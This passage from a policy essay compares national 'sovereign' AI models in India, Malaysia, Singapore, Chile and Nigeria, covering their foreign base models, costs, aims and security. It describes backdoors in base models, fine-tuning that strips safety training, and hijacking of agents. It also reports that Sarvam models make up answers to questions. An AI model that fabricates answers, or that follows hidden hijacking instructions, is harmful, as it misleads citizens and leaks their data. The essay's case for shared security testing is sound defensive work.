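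The company's founder, Pratyush Kumar, went further, saying, "Everything that Sarvam has built is from scratch, with no data dependency," as quoted in Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026). This appears to conflict with Sarvam's own account, in which the company lists general web data among its training text and says that its fine-tuning prompts came from open datasets. Sarvam also used a lot of synthetic text, meaning text generated by a model. If a foreign model generated any of it, Sarvam's models could have picked up some of that model's behavior. CrowdStrike found this kind of transfer when it tested a different model, which had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers.

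Sarvam 105B was trained on American hardware. NVIDIA says the training used more than 4,096 of its H100 chips, along with its networking equipment and software. The US government could not switch off the model now that its weights are public, but it could delay the next version by blocking chip exports.

A second Indian project, the university consortium BharatGen, has announced a model with 17 billion weights that it says it built from scratch. BharatGen received 9.89 billion rupees, roughly $100 million, from the Mission, according to Business Today's *The Sarvam moment* (2026). The estimate for the 70-billion example suggests that a grant of this size could pay for several such models, including staff.

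Malaysia's ILMU is harder to classify. The conglomerate YTL launched it in August 2025. Professor Chan of Universiti Malaya, YTL's partner in the project, says in W.Media's *ILMU* that it is a foundation model built from scratch, not fine-tuned from another model. YTL did not disclose the model's cost. The Exchange Asia's *YTL Power Unveils Ilmu, Malaysia’s First Locally Developed Large Language Model* (2025) reports only that the company's AI investments, including a large data centre, had passed 20 billion ringgit.

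In March 2026 YTL added Ilmu-Nemo-30B, a version of one of Nvidia's open Nemotron models fine-tuned on Malaysian data. The Star's *YTL AI Labs partners Nvidia to boost Malaysia’s AI capabilities with Ilmu-Nemo-30B* (2026) reports that the fine-tuning raised the score on a test of Malay-language knowledge by 23%. YTL presents this model, too, as part of Malaysia's sovereign AI. A ministry that buys "ILMU" therefore has to ask whether it is getting Ilmu-Nemo-30B, with its American base, or the other model, which apparently has none.

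AI Singapore, the national AI programme, has been open about building on foreign models. Earlier versions of its SEA-LION models used Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 it released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, with technical support from Alibaba's cloud business. According to TechNode's *Singapore’s national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba’s Qwen* (2025), Alibaba had trained the base model on 36 trillion tokens, and the new version was trained on another 100 billion in South-East Asian languages. The added regional text was therefore less than 0.3% of the model's total training data.

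AI Singapore's newer *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* also starts from a Qwen model, but its developers changed it only through post-training, the stage after the model has learned from bulk text. The project has moved toward lighter adaptation in its Qwen-based models.

GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* describes SEA-LION variants built on four base models: Llama, Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the Swiss model Apertus. SEA-LION is therefore not tied to Alibaba. If China stopped publishing weights, AI Singapore could use its regional data to train another base. This is good protection against losing one supplier and costs far less than training a model from scratch, but it does not protect against a backdoor in whichever base a ministry uses.

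Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) led the development of Latam-GPT with partners in 15 countries, building it by further training the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. CENIA put in about $300,000, and the regional development bank CAF committed another $250,000, according to Rivero (2026) in *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities*. CENIA trained the first version on Amazon's cloud and planned to do later training on a supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile, according to Particle News' *Chile Launches Latam-GPT, Open-Source AI Model Built for Latin America*. In the model card, CENIA warns users that Meta's licence still applies.

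Nigeria's N-ATLAS is the lightest of these adaptations. The government partnered with Awarri, a Lagos start-up, in September 2024, according to TechCabal's *Nigeria wants an AI that speaks like its people* (2025). Awarri's model card, *N-ATLaS-LLM*, describes a version of Meta's Llama-3 with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on about 918,000 examples in English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Awarri translated some of the material with Google Translate and OpenAI's models, so American systems shaped the fine-tuning data as well as the base model.

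A product built on SEA-LION v4 derives from a Chinese model, and one built on N-ATLAS derives from an American one. India may ask critical sectors to put Indian models first, and it would then have to specify whether a fine-tuned foreign model counts as Indian. Otherwise, a vendor could comply by fine-tuning a foreign model with $26 of computing and renaming it.

### What officials say the models are for

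Security is the stated reason for some of these projects, but not for most of them.

The push toward domestic models is clearest in India. Business Today describes BharatGen's model as an attempt to reduce dependence on foreign AI systems and strengthen domestic control of the technology. Sarvam co-founder Vivek Raghavan said that "sovereignty matters much more in AI than building the biggest models", according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam, Gnani.ai launches advanced AI models at the IndiaAI summit*. These statements reflect a fear of losing access to foreign models and do not imply that anyone in India has found a hidden fault in one.

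Singapore's reasons are industrial and linguistic. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (Tan, 2025), a senior minister of state says the S$70 million programme behind SEA-LION and a sister model exists to drive innovation, build research skills and develop talent. He calls SEA-LION a model grounded in the region and "not a frontier model competing on the global leaderboards". He doesn't mention leaks, backdoors or cut-offs. Singapore has also moved its national model to Alibaba's Qwen, which a government mainly worried about Chinese developers would be unlikely to do.

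Nigeria's minister for the digital economy, Bosun Tijani, called N-ATLAS "a national commitment to unity, inclusion, and global contribution", according to ThisDay (2025). Those goals also give Nigerians a reason to want a model that handles Hausa and Yoruba better, whether or not they trust Meta.

At the launch of Latam-GPT, Chile's president at the time, Gabriel Boric, said, "Here we're defending our identity and our right to exist." He also called the region a "sovereign player" in the coming economy, according to AFP's *Latam-GPT* (2026). His language could be about security or culture. CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto, gave a more ordinary example, saying that a large American model asked for help with a school lesson will probably give an answer about George Washington. Florez comes closer to a security argument when he asks who decides what gets censored, priced out or withdrawn. A model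 derived from Llama only partly addresses these concerns about bias and access.

Malaysia's ILMU model was promoted on both cultural and security grounds. When it launched, Digital Minister Gobind Singh Deo praised it for preserving the country's linguistic and cultural identity, according to YTL Power's *YTL AI Labs Launches ILMU* (2025). YTL also listed security as a selling point, but the security it offered consisted mostly of storing data inside Malaysia.

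Malaysia's government gave an explicit security reason for a different project, a sovereign AI cloud on which it plans to spend 2 billion ringgit ($486 million). It wants to keep classified information and personal data from being exposed to foreign laws, according to The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development* (2026). The communications regulator says the data will stay in Malaysia's "possession, custody and control". The regulator probably chose this wording deliberately, since it almost exactly matches the American CLOUD Act.

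In November 2026 the United States offered $50 million toward this cloud, and American technology companies may take part. Malaysia says it will decide on the design, purchasing and operating arrangements. The operating arrangements matter most, because US authorities could still use the CLOUD Act to obtain the data if an American company runs the machines or holds the encryption keys.

Fear of foreign legal demands pushes Malaysia toward domestic hosting, which is the right remedy for that concern. Domestic models serve other needs, mainly language, skills and long-term bargaining power, but the two look like one policy because both are called "sovereign".

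### What such a model can do today

A country that copied the 70-billion-parameter example using the same methods would end up with something like Llama 3.1, which it could download for free and whose training data stops in December 2023. The reason to spend money on training is to have control over the model, or to use newer methods that produce a better model with the same amount of computing.

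Sarvam shows what newer methods can achieve. In its own tests, Sarvam 105B scored about the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528 on a mathematics competition, 88.3% against 87.5%, but did worse at repairing real software, 45% against 57.6%. The company says its models beat much larger ones in Indian languages. (It used an American model, Gemini 3, as the judge, with reference answers from another, Claude Opus 4.)

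Independent test results are less favorable. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gave the larger model 18 on its general index in April, while OpenAI's free gpt-oss-120B, about the same size, scored 33. On a test of coding and other command-line tasks, Sarvam 105B succeeded 1.5% of the time, compared with 20.5% for a Chinese model of similar size. Both Sarvam models also tended to answer questions they should have declined, making up many of the answers.

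That last tendency would be a serious fault in a public chatbot that tells people which benefits they can claim. It may matter less when a ministry uses a model to summarise letters, because the facts are in the letters. For that job, good handling of local languages could outweigh a low coding score.

An advantage of training from scratch is that developers can choose how the model splits text into tokens. Sarvam designed its method so that words in all 22 of India's official languages take fewer tokens, while SEA-LION v4.5 keeps the tokens Alibaba chose. If a word takes two tokens instead of six, a ministry can process about three times as much text on the same chips.

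Adapting a strong foreign model usually gives better results for the money, but it can also damage the model. Florez reports that continued training on regional text reduced accuracy on a standard test of general knowledge from 73% to 63%, as the model lost some of what it had learned in Meta's original training. The team tried to limit the loss by training in smaller steps and mixing science material back in.

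### Whether a national model is more secure

A weaker model made by a small team could be easier to attack than the foreign one it replaces. Large developers employ people year-round to test their models with new jailbreaks and hidden instructions, and few national projects can afford that. Sarvam did some of this work, using automated attacks to find prompts that broke its models' rules, covering risks specific to India, and training the models on safe answers. But nobody appears to have published a hijacking test of the Sarvam models, SEA-LION, Latam-GPT, N-ATLAS or ILMU comparable to CAISI's tests of DeepSeek.

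Adapting a model can also remove protections the original developer built in. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which ten carefully chosen training examples, costing less than $0.20 to use, compromised a model's safety training. Although those examples were deliberately adversarial, a national developer that adds hundreds of thousands of examples should not assume that the base model's test results still apply.

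N-ATLAS illustrates the problem of quality control. Human reviewers gave its Hausa answers 5 out of 5 for usefulness but 1.11 for bias and fairness. They made only 140 evaluations, and a gap that wide suggests they may have understood the scale differently. The developers acknowledge bias problems and list reducing them as future work.

A ministry can limit what a weak model can access, as it would with a strong one, but this works well only for tasks like summaries and poorly for agents. On present evidence, a ministry that needs an agent to read outside mail should choose the model that does best in the ministry's own attack tests, and it has no reason to expect that model to be domestic.

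### Surveillance and censorship at home

The four fears are all about dangers from abroad, but someone who writes to a ministry to complain about the police may fear the police more than they fear DeepSeek.

Keeping citizens' letters in the country protects them from foreign legal demands, but the country's own security services can still get them easily. If many ministries use one national service, its logs could show who complains about what. A government could also ask the developer to make the model avoid certain subjects, as China already does through its rules on "core socialist values". It would have more influence over a developer that depends on its grants than over Meta.

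There seems to be no documented case of any of these five projects serving surveillance or political censorship. But the usual promises against such uses offer little protection. The N-ATLAS licence, for example, forbids surveillance, discriminatory profiling, and military or intelligence use. But the ministry that oversees the model also helps to issue the licence, so in practice the ban does not bind the ministry, which is best placed to break it. The licence also limits each organisation to 1,000 active users without a separate agreement, and lets the government and Awarri withdraw permission from anyone who breaks the terms. A local newspaper or opposition party that built a service on N-ATLAS would therefore depend on the state for access to the model.

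Stated values can be vague as well. YTL says its work with Nvidia helps Malaysia develop AI aligned with the nation's "cultural, linguistic, and ethical values". That could mean addressing an elderly person politely in Malay or declining to discuss a politician's trial.

A government can best answer doubts about a national model by publishing its weights. Anyone can then compare the model's answers on sensitive subjects with a foreign model's, and run a copy whose logs the government never sees. The head of the IndiaAI Mission has said that the models it sponsors will be public, and Sarvam has released its two. Publishing the weights doesn't protect text sent to a government server, though. That requires a law on who may read the logs and a court willing to enforce it, and without them a country gains little privacy by replacing a foreign service with a national one.

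### Building and testing together

Small countries can split the cost of a model. Latam-GPT's $550,000 budget, divided equally among 15 countries, comes to about $37,000 each. Even the $8.75 million of computing for the 70-billion-parameter example would come to less than $600,000 each. Latin America suits this arrangement because most of its people speak Spanish or Portuguese. South-East Asian countries would have to agree on how much of the training text should be in Thai, Vietnamese, Malay and other languages.

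Political commitment is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Rivero recalls that South American governments announced a shared fibre-optic network in 2009 to reduce their dependence on internet routes through the United States. They never built it, and the regional body behind it collapsed in 2019 after political disagreements. An AI project needs steadier commitment, because a model that nobody updates soon falls behind. Rivero also expects large companies to adapt their products to the region cheaply if they see a market there.

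Soto's case for Latam-GPT is that it trains people. He compares researchers without a model to scientists who want to study magnetic resonance imaging without a scanner. More than 200 collaborators have worked on Latam-GPT. Their experience is directly relevant to the shortage of testers, because someone who has trained a model and watched it forget things is better prepared to examine DeepSeek's next one.

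Countries could also share the testing without building anything together. If a laboratory with 20 specialists cost $3 million a year (an invented figure), fifteen countries could run it for $200,000 each, and one finding about an open-weight model would be useful to them all. Members could write hijacking attacks in their own languages, keep the exact tests secret from developers, and rerun one another's experiments on the same downloaded weights. A ministry would then need to test only its own set-up.

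Some of the tests a joint laboratory would need already exist. The Latam-GPT team has produced 200,000 questions about the region from a public database, and another 2,000 from six months of conversations with Latin American users. South-East Asia has a shared set of language tests called SEA-HELM. These measure knowledge and language, not security, and AI Singapore evaluated its own Qwen-based model. A joint laboratory should be separate from anyone whose model it tests. Artificial Analysis launched a safety index in December 2026 that checks whether models keep refusing harmful requests under common attacks. The index would help in assessing a public chatbot, but it does not replace a test for hijacking.

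*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes a much more ambitious multilateral institution, comparable in role to the International Atomic Energy Agency and supported by chips whose past workloads can be verified. The comparison is limited because inspectors can find missing uranium by counting what remains, whereas copying a file of weights leaves the original in place. A testing laboratory would not need inspection powers to test models whose weights are published, but it would still depend on the American companies for access to closed models.

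Members would also disagree about political slant, since one government may teach in its schools what another considers propaganda. They should find it easier to agree that an agent must not email case files to a stranger, so hijacking is the sensible place to start. Backdoors would remain difficult to find even with a larger budget, because the trigger is unknown. But if fifteen countries ran the same model and compared its faulty summaries, they would have a better chance of noticing that the same company's name kept disappearing.
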